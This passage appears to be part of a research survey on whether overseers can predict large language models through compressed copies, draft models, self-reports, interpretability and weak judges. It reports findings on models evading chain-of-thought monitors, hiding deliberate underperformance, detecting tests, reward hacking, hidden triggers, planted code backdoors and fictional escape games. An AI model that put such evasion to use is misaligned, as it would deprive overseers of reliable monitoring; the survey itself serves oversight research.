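Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the amount of training text is what makes quantization more damaging. They followed open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, the damage from quantization stayed roughly constant over about ten trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. The researchers also trained models with 160 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and quantization damaged all of them about equally after the learning rate had fallen. In an even smaller model, the damage did grow with the amount of text, but slowly.

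Results from newer models also suggest that the extrapolation was too pessimistic. Llama-3.1-8B is slightly larger than the hypothetical seven-billion-parameter model, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Helcig and colleagues found that a 4-bit copy made with a newer method predicted the original's next tokens with an extra loss of only about 0.017. The extrapolated figure is more than twenty times as high, though the comparison is rough because the methods and test texts differ. Long training does seem to make networks somewhat less compressible, but developers can still store models at about 4 bits per weight.

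### How much information a parameter holds

Another approach is to measure how much a network can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so storing one takes 16 bits, and storing all five facts takes about 47 bits per person. Because the facts are random, a model can answer questions about them only by storing them. They varied the number of people and the size of the model, and estimated the stored information from the model's accuracy.

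The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. When seven eighths of the training text described people who rarely appeared again, the models stored up to 20 times less about the people who appeared 100 times.

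*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) reports training models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits and each string 704. A model that has memorised a string gives its tokens high probabilities, so the string can be encoded in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount memorised. As the researchers added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the additional bits in the weights held no memorised information.

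These figures depend on the set-up. With a similar method, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter in models that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.00 bits per parameter in a small set of weights added to a trained model. All of these figures are lower bounds, since better training might store more.

The capacity also limits compression. If a network has stored 2 bits of random facts per parameter, any description that reproduces its answers must need at least about 2 bits per parameter too, because random facts can't be encoded in fewer bits than they contain. The program that invented the people would be a shorter description, but only for someone who has it and its random seed. For seven billion parameters, the limit is 1.75 GB, so a language model this full of unrelated facts could shrink to no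 less than half the size of the 4-bit copy.

Ordinary models are probably not so full of unrelated facts. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, though only in models with up to 20 million parameters. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters could memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens if it trained on 15 trillion tokens. Most of what it learns must then be regularities that many passages share. In Morris and colleagues' experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity and only then began to generalise. This supports interpretability researchers' expectation that networks contain general rules, but it does not show that the rules are few or that people could understand them.

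### What a short description would guarantee

A short description would also help to show that a network works on new inputs. Suppose that a code chosen before training can describe the finished network in |*h*| bits, and that the network makes errors at a rate of $\hat{R}$ on *n* independent training examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its true error rate *R* on inputs of the same kind satisfies

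$$R \leq \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits many examples by luck. For a network that takes up 3.5 GB, or 28 billion bits, and a billion independent documents, the second term is about 3.1. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the guarantee rules out no error rate. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require compressing the network to 3.6 MB or using about a trillion documents. Counting every token as an example would make *n* large enough, but neighbouring tokens are not independent.

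Researchers first got around this by restricting how language models were trained, similar to the short list *z* above, so that the models would compress well. The guarantees were no longer empty, but the models predicted text much worse than ordinary ones. Even a good bound of this kind covers only average performance on inputs like the training data, so it does not rule out failures that are one in a million or caused by an attacker's chosen input.

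### Small models that match larger ones

Developers can reduce model size much more by training a new, smaller model than by compressing an old one. Lillicrap and Kording cite SqueezeNet, a 2016 image-recognition network that matched the accuracy of the earlier AlexNet with 50 times fewer parameters. Similarly, the base version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash language model mostly beats that of the larger V3.2.

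*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) discusses the Densing Law, a proposed regularity in which the capability a model achieves per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li's example is a model with seven billion parameters from 2026 that matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on broad knowledge and reasoning tests. That tenfold reduction took three years but would take only about one under the law, so the exact rate is doubtful. Even the slower rate implies that the 2023 model was at least ten times larger than its test scores required. Quantizing that model would have reduced its size only about fourfold, so the limits of today's compressors are poor evidence that a capability has no shorter description.

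However, the new model does not describe the old one. The two can get the same test score with different answers, so an overseer cannot find out what the old model will do on a particular input by running the new one. Some of the improvement may also come from training that prepares models for well-known tests.

Li argues that only some abilities fit into ever fewer parameters. Better methods can make reasoning or following instructions more compact, but no method can derive the founding year of an obscure student competition, so a model has to store it. That takes about 9 bits if the year could be any between 1500 and 2025. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity and tested models of known size on them, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91% of the variation.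 If facts followed the Densing Law, accuracy for models of the same size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, but the estimated rise was 0.13 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Li removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not, which favours this result by making accuracy look more closely tied to size. This is less of a problem for the comparison between old and new models of the same size, where the difference from the Densing Law is large.

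These measurements support Lillicrap and Kording's claim that knowledge of a complicated world resists compression, but the claim is too broad if it also covers skills. This distinction helps an overseer that can look things up, because facts are easier to get elsewhere than skills. The measurements provide little support for the separate claim that a network's computations are irreducible. Quantization does not test that claim, because the quantized copy goes through the same layers as the original. The smaller models show that less computation can achieve the same scores, but not that it can produce the same outputs.

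### Using a compressed copy in a safety test

An overseer with little computing power might want to test a compressed copy of a network instead of the original. Moderately compressed copies are very similar to their originals. Helcig and colleagues fed answers from Qwen3-8B, a language model, through a copy with 5.7 bits per parameter. Both models ranked the same token first at 98.1% of the 6,531 positions. The disagreements mainly involved synonyms and punctuation, and the researchers found no factual errors among them. But they used only 15 prompts, far too few to reveal rare behaviour.

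Heavier compression can change many answers without changing the score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that about as many wrong answers become correct as correct ones become wrong, and they call these changes "flips". They also found that compressed models with accuracy similar to the original's on multiple-choice tests did significantly worse at writing free text. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 published evaluations of compressed models and found 145 in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of these, more than 7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In the most extreme case, about a third of the 198 answers changed, with 34 becoming wrong and 34 becoming right.

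*Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024) compared BERT-large, an older language model, with five compressed versions on questions about short texts. The compressed versions made largely different errors from the original, and each got some questions right that the original got wrong. Testing a compressed version can therefore miss failures of the original and show failures that the original doesn't have.

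Unusual inputs are a particular concern. Many quantization methods choose the rounding that does the least damage on a sample of text, and Helcig and colleagues used 512 samples to decide how many bits each layer should get. This procedure does not limit the error on inputs unlike the sample, such as a strange string of characters that an attacker found by trial and error. Rare facts are also at risk. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models filled to capacity lost well over half of their stored knowledge when quantized to 4 bits, and a benchmark that mostly tests common facts might not show such a loss.

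Simple arithmetic limits what a test of the copy can prove. Suppose that the original and the copy differ in whether their output is harmful on a share *d* of all inputs. If the copy fails at a rate of $r_C$ and the original at a rate of $r_O$, then

$$|r_O - r_C| \leq d$$

If *d* could be as high as 7%, the original could fail on up to 7% of inputs even if the copy never fails. To show by testing alone that *d* is below one in a million, the overseer would have to run both models about three million times, and those runs would already test the original. Only an exact copy avoids this problem, but it saves just a third of the memory and needs as many calculations as the original.

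An inexact copy is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. The overseer can search the copy with little compute for inputs that lead to harmful outputs, then try those inputs on the original. Any failure that recurs in the original is real, whatever the value of *d*, but the search may miss others.

The reverse problem arises when developers test the original model and users get a copy. Li cites a study in which 11 of 31 online services offering Meta's Llama models produced outputs with different probabilities from those of the published weights. Compression is one possible cause. A safety test of the published weights does not fully cover such a service, so the overseer also has to test the version people use.

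## How much of a large model smaller predictors capture

A quantized copy of a network predicts the original well but needs about as many calculations. An overseer with much less computation needs a predictor that requires fewer calculations, such as a far smaller model, a statistic of past behaviour or an explanation. Researchers have measured how much of a large model's behaviour each of these predicts correctly. Nearly all the measurements are averages, and a predictor with a good average can still miss the rare behaviour that an overseer most wants to foresee.

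### Small models that draft for large ones

Some of the most direct measurements come from speculative decoding, a technique for making language models faster. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This saves time because the large model normally runs once for every token it writes, but can process several existing tokens in parallel.

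*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out the usual rule. If the large model gives a drafted token the probability *p* and the draft model gave it the probability *q*, the software accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability (*p*) than the draft model does (*q*), with each token's chance proportional to *p* − *q*.

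Suppose the large model gives "red" a probability of 70% and "blue" 30%, while the draft model gives "red" 50%, "blue" 40% and "green" 10%. The software always accepts "red", accepts "blue" three times out of four and never accepts "green". It therefore accepts 80% of the drafted words and replaces the other 20% with "red". The finished text contains "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%, which are exactly the large model's own probabilities. A bad draft model slows generation without changing these probabilities.

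The acceptance rate therefore measures how well the small model predicts the large one. According to *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), it equals one minus the total variation distance between the two models' probabilities. Helcig and colleagues used the same overlap to compare compressed models with their originals. The measure is generous because a small model can get a perfect score by matching the large model's probabilities, even though nobody can predict a random choice. In the example, a second run of the large model would pick the same word as the first only 58% of the time.

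As with compressed copies, predicting most single tokens correctly does not mean predicting long outputs exactly. If the software accepts each token with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, its chance of accepting a whole 100-token draft is 0.8<sup>100</sup>, or about two in ten billion. Real tokens are not independent. *PARD-2* (2026) found that acceptance rates for Llama-3.1-8B rise strongly with the large model's confidence, so the software may accept routine passages far more often than this calculation implies, and unusual ones far less often.

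Measured acceptance rates vary widely. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, each pass of the large model yielded an average of 3.7 tokens over the first 10,000 tokens of an answer, but only 1.5 over the last 10,000. If these figures include the token that the large model always adds, and every drafted token has the same chance of being accepted, they correspond to acceptance rates of about 73% and 33%. With another drafting method, EAGLE-3, the average fell to 1.1 after about 20,000 tokens, which makes the draft almost useless. The decline also appeared with large models of up to 122 billion parameters.

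*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) found that acceptance did not decline over long answers when the drafts came from an independent small language model instead of a component trained specially for drafting. This suggests that the decline occurs because the special components do worse on long answers, probably because their training texts were shorter, and not because a large model becomes harder to predict the longer it reasons. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, examined 99,768 drafted tokens from 200 prompts and found that the type of task predicted acceptance better than how far ahead the draft model was writing. The draft consistently contributed more than one token per step only in casual chat.

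An overseer would predict less accurately than these rates suggest. The large model corrects each of the draft model's mistakes, so the draft model never has to continue from its own errors. An overseer forecasting a whole answer would get no such corrections. It also couldn't use the same checking step, because that requires running the entire large model on every drafted token.

The acceptance rate is as uninformative about rare events as the agreement between a compressed copy and its original. At a rate of 80%, the small model may assign zero probability to something the large one does 20% of the time. To rule out a one-in-a-million event this way, an overseer would need an acceptance rate of 99.9999%. A model that writes a fraudulent account number once in a million payments has almost the same acceptance rate as one that never does.

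### Asking the model about itself

An overseer could also ask the large model what it would do, which takes only a short answer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model predicts itself better than another model can. They asked about a property of a hypothetical answer, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, because a model asked for the whole answer could simply answer the original question. The models had to reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

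At first they did hardly better than someone who always guesses the most common reply. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six datasets that they had kept out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. For comparison, they trained other models on the same examples:

| Model whose behaviour is the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
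|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. A lack of examples does not explain the gap, because in a separate test with varying amounts of data, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Greater capability is evidently not enough for exact prediction, even of a weaker model.

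In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, without training it on questions about its new behaviour. When GPT-4o then predicted its own behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They suggest that a model may work out its answer in earlier layers and the property of that answer in later ones.

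That would explain why the method failed for long answers. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the mood of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The method therefore succeeded on questions that an overseer could answer just as easily by running the model, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge.

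*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) disputes that a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from introspection. Two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each bad at learning to predict the other. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the critics found that models predict similar models better, and that a model's only advantage in predicting itself is that it is most similar to itself. The 2026 paper argues that a model does benefit from access to the abstractions it has learned, though this doesn't show that it is aware of its own processing. Both sides can agree that a network is predicted well by one very similar to it, but this is little help to an overseer that has to be smaller.

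Newer models still make simple mistakes when predicting their own behavior. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes a school mathematics problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved it. With a short misleading statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini did so in all ten. When asked whether the statement would change the answer, both models answered no.

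Zeng and colleagues also correct for a flaw in average accuracy. If changes to a prompt alter a model's answer in only 5% of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time without using any information about the individual cases. The problem is far worse for rare events, where a predictor that always predicts "no" is almost always right but misses every event. The researchers therefore count only the improvement over a constant guess. By this measure, current models have some skill at predicting themselves, and extra training improved it in three families of models, but the improvement did not consistently come from privileged access.

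### What other models reveal

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether such self-reports describe the particular model or just AI models in general. They used nine tests, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who objects to a correct answer. For each test, they measured how often each of twelve model versions showed the behaviour under different conditions, then compared these rates with various predictions. A correlation of 1 means that a prediction rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means that it gave no information about which conditions were worse.

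| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

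The best predictor does not consult the model whose behavior it predicts. In the test of how often models give in to objections, Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, whereas the average of the other models ranked the subjects with a correlation of 0.37. Self-reports were also biased. When a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

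An overseer can thus learn something about a new model with little work by looking up what older ones did, provided the models behave alike. In a test of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), other models' behaviour had a correlation of 0.89 with the target model's. In one test of whether agents keep to a policy during a long task, the correlation was −0.09. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation in the policy tests was specific to the individual model. This predictor would miss a failure that no earlier model had, however well it did on average.

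### Forecasting behaviour that testing has not shown

Forecasting a rare behaviour requires a statistic that is informative even when the behaviour has not occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a certain behaviour. A program can calculate from the model's token probabilities how likely the model is to write a particular harmful phrase, even if thousands of sampled answers never contain it. The forecast extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test to the higher ones that will probably occur when many more users send queries.

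Suppose, for illustration, that one test query in 10 has a probability of at least 10<sup>−16</sup> of eliciting the behaviour, one in 100 has at least 10<sup>−8</sup> and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent halves each time the queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour at least 1% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 10% of the time. A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

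The researchers tried to forecast how many queries would have an elicitation probability above a threshold that no query in the test had reached. They mostly measured the probability of revealing keywords, because the probabilities of complete harmful answers tended to be too small. Extrapolating only from the extreme values gave good forecasts in all the settings they tried. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the logarithms of the probabilities, gave moderately low estimates for the most dangerous queries, which led to extreme underestimates of how common such queries would be.

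Such forecasts address rare events much more directly than acceptance rates or self-reports. However, they assume that users' queries come from the same source as the test queries and that the danger grows smoothly from mild cases to bad ones. A model with a hidden trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, would have an elicitation probability near zero for every test query, so the extrapolation would not reveal the trigger. An attacker who searches for the worst query breaks the first assumption. Even an accurate forecast gives the overseer only a frequency, so it does not identify which queries to block.

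### Explanations that stand in for a model

A faithful explanation should also predict what a network does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replaced the ReLU-like layers of a language model with a transcoder and left the attention mechanism unchanged. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, imitates a layer's computation with a few active features. In this transcoder, a feature that reads the activity at one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer.

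The best replacement for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features. It agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had selected prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. This excludes easy tokens, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. It also excludes the original's mistakes, which matter most to an overseer.

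The replacement fails partly because its features do not fully reproduce the activity inside the model. The average error was about 11.5% in the small model, with 88 features active per token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, it was 21.7%, even with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token. These errors accumulate from one layer to the next.

To study an individual answer, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing activity back and fix the attention to the values it had in the original model. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly. Calculating the correction requires first running the original on the same prompt, so the corrected version can explain an answer afterwards but cannot predict it.

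The explanation of a single answer is also much smaller than the replacement model. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, a diagram with 236 parts had a completeness score of 0.87. This score is roughly the share of important influences that come from identified features rather than unexplained error. Cutting the diagram to 55 parts lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 parts lowered the score to 0.58. A person can study 55 parts, but each diagram covers only one token of one answer.

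Ameisen and colleagues checked the diagrams by altering features in the original model. The strength of the link between two features in a diagram predicted fairly well how much suppressing one changed the other, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of larger changes were reasonable one layer later but became much worse over many layers. The diagrams also don't explain the model's attention. For example, the model correctly chose 1945 in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, but the diagram did not explain how the model recognised the right option.

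Unusual inputs were the hardest to explain. In one case, the model refused a request for malicious software that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly everything in the diagram for the disguised words was unexplained error, so the researchers could not trace why the model had refused. An attacker would deliberately look for such inputs.

### Two views of what interpretability can achieve

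In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful requests using an autoencoder's features, but a simple weighted sum of the model's internal activity did better, especially on requests unlike the training examples. Later that year, the team moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks towards methods it could test on specific safety problems.

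Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued the opposite in an April 2025 essay. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, somewhat as a brain scan reveals disease, and urged other companies to invest more in it. He cited an exercise in which one group planted a fault in a model and several other groups looked for it. Most of them found it, and some of those used interpretability tools.

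The two positions are about predicting different things. A tool can find a planted fault without predicting half of a model's tokens correctly, so the replacement models' errors do not refute Amodei. Google DeepMind's result is more relevant, because detecting harmful requests is the kind of coarse prediction he has in mind, and a method that used less compute and explained nothing about the model did it better. Finding one planted fault is encouraging, but it gives little idea of how many natural faults the same tools would miss.

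### Networks built to be easier to explain

OpenAI has tried to make the network simpler instead of improving the explanation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of a model as they could without losing its performance on the task. They call what remains a circuit.

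On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely, so the model was using it. They could make a circuit as accurate as they wanted by keeping more connections. The circuits therefore capture almost all of the behaviour on these tasks, which no replacement model of an ordinary network has achieved.

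A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had explanations that passed the paper's checks, but this was not true of ordinary models such as Pythia-70m.

These results cover small models and tasks the researchers chose in advance. A circuit explains what the network does on one kind of input, but the same weight may do something else on other inputs, including ones nobody has tried. The method also doesn't explain the models people already use. OpenAI's researchers have trained a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. An overseer who relied on the sparse model would still need to know how often the two models differ.

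### The part of a model's activity that it can put into words

An account may also be short because it covers only the part of the computation that matters for certain decisions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, reports such a part in Claude models. The researchers calculated, across 1,000 passages of text, how activity at each layer affects the words that a model writes later, which gave every token in the vocabulary its own pattern of activity. Around 25 of these patterns are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

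The patterns often represent something the model has inferred but not written. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider before it can continue with "8". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to "6". In 50 questions that need a similar unwritten step, the replacement produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

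In a further test with 90 prompts, the researchers used a different method to identify the model's representation of the unspoken step, then split it into the part that the word patterns could describe and the remainder. Replacing the first part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, although that part contained only about 10–15% of the variation. Replacing the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when the researchers kept the word patterns fixed.

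Other behaviour hardly depends on that part. Researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten most active patterns had almost no effect on multiple-choice tests or on judging whether a text was positive or negative, but suppressing them across enough layers reduced the accuracy of two-step reasoning almost to zero.

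For an overseer, the patterns may be most useful as warnings. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared inside the model, apparently because it had detected that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour it had not shown before. This could help with rare events, because a test is more informative if an overseer can tell when the model has detected it. But the success rates come from questions with a known hidden step, and harmful behaviour as automatic as writing Spanish may never appear among the words.

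### Written reasoning as an account of the answer

Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read it without special tools because it is in ordinary language. But it can be misleading if the model reaches its answer in some other way.

Models seem to depend on written reasoning when a task requires many steps. In the Anthropic experiments, suppressing the word patterns hurt the model's performance on school mathematics much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The written steps probably held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its internal activity. A complicated harmful plan might leave similar traces in writing.

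A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. When asked to explain biased answers, the models generally gave other justifications and did not mention the bias. An overseer who reads such an explanation may predict the next answer correctly without learning what produced it, and will then be wrong when the hidden cause changes.

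Developers nevertheless now rely on reading this reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this practice a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to avoid detection in tests, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

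These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That comparison is good evidence about fairly common misbehaviour, provided the monitor catches the same share of it in both models. If the monitor relies partly on written reasoning, some of the decrease could come from cases it no longer catches. Even if a perfect monitor flagged none of 54,000 tasks, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that misbehaviour occurs in fewer than one task in 18,000. OpenAI says its findings underline the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

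## Whether weak judges keep up with stronger models

Scalable oversight works only if judges stay accurate as the capability gap between them and the models they judge widens. Researchers test this by having a weaker model or a layperson judge a stronger model on tasks with known answers. A judge who does well today may still fail with a later model, so the trend in accuracy as models improve matters as much as the current score.

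### Separate ratings for the overseer and the system

Engels and colleagues pitted overseers against evaders in four games played by language models. In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the evaders. In Mafia, a party game, the villagers try to identify the player who is secretly working against them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects programs for hidden faults. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping, in a story that a third model narrates.

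The models played both roles, and each received one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an evader. The researchers then compared these ratings with general skill, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. As a formula, their model, in which general skill *g* affects the rating in a game only between two thresholds, is

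$$E(g) = E_{\min} + \alpha\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(g - g_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(g - g_2)\right]$$

Here $E_{\min}$ is the lowest rating, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the thresholds, and the slope α is the number of rating points added by each point of general skill between the thresholds. The overseer and the evader can have different slopes. If the overseer's slope is steeper, progress in AI favours oversight in that game, provided the overseer improves as fast as the system it oversees.

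| Game | Overseer's rating as general skill rises | Evader's rating as general skill rises | Success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays about the same | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, the judge in Debate is less than two percentage points better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. Debate looks far better than the other three games, but a player who acts at random almost never wins those.

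All the success rates are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and no pair was 400 points apart. The estimates also assume that ratings keep rising in a straight line. The evaders were instructed to evade, and may have done so less well than a system trained for it. The result for Backdoor Code is also less alarming than the slopes imply, because although stronger models more often managed to plant a working fault, overseers detected those faults about as often as the ones from weaker models.

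### Oversight in several steps

The success rates in the table are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If it succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the system that people want to control. Let *G* be the gap in general skill between the first overseer and the final system, and *D* the gap between their ratings in the game. If both slopes are 1 and the *n* steps are equally large, the chance that every step succeeds is

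$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D - G + G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

Suppose that *G* is 400 and *D* is 0. The first overseer is then as good at the game as the final system, despite having much less general skill, because the game favours overseers. Splitting the gap into smaller steps gives the overseer an advantage at each one:

| Steps | Overseer's advantage at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
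|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 points | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 points | 85% | 52% |
| 5 | 320 points | 86% | 48% |

The overseer's overall chance of success is higher with two steps than with one, but with five it is lower than with a single step. Each additional step makes the individual contests easier by a smaller amount and adds another contest that the overseer has to win.

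If the game favours neither side at equal general skill, *D* is also 400. A single step then succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, because the overseer is at a disadvantage in every contest. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best here. If the game overwhelmingly favours the overseer, the best strategy approaches one step for every 174 points of general skill. Nested oversight can therefore only extend an advantage that the overseer already has.

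The formula treats the steps as independent, but a model that passes one check with an undetected flaw may be a worse overseer in the next. Developers would also have to repeat the process for later systems. If each attempt had a 51.7% chance of success, the chance of succeeding three times in a row would be 14%.

### Debates about programs and puzzles

Debate can help a weak judge more than the games suggest, at least when the judge can check the debaters' claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged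 solutions after hearing only the proposer, which is called consultancy.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. For each type of answer, correct or incorrect, precision *P* is the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that are right, and recall *R* is the share of such answers that the judge identifies. The score is the average over the two types of

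$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it identifies none of the incorrect ones.

| Task | Debaters (share of tasks solved alone) | Judge (share of tasks solved alone) | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
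| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The two small changes are not statistically significant. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so part of the gain depends on how the instructions are worded.

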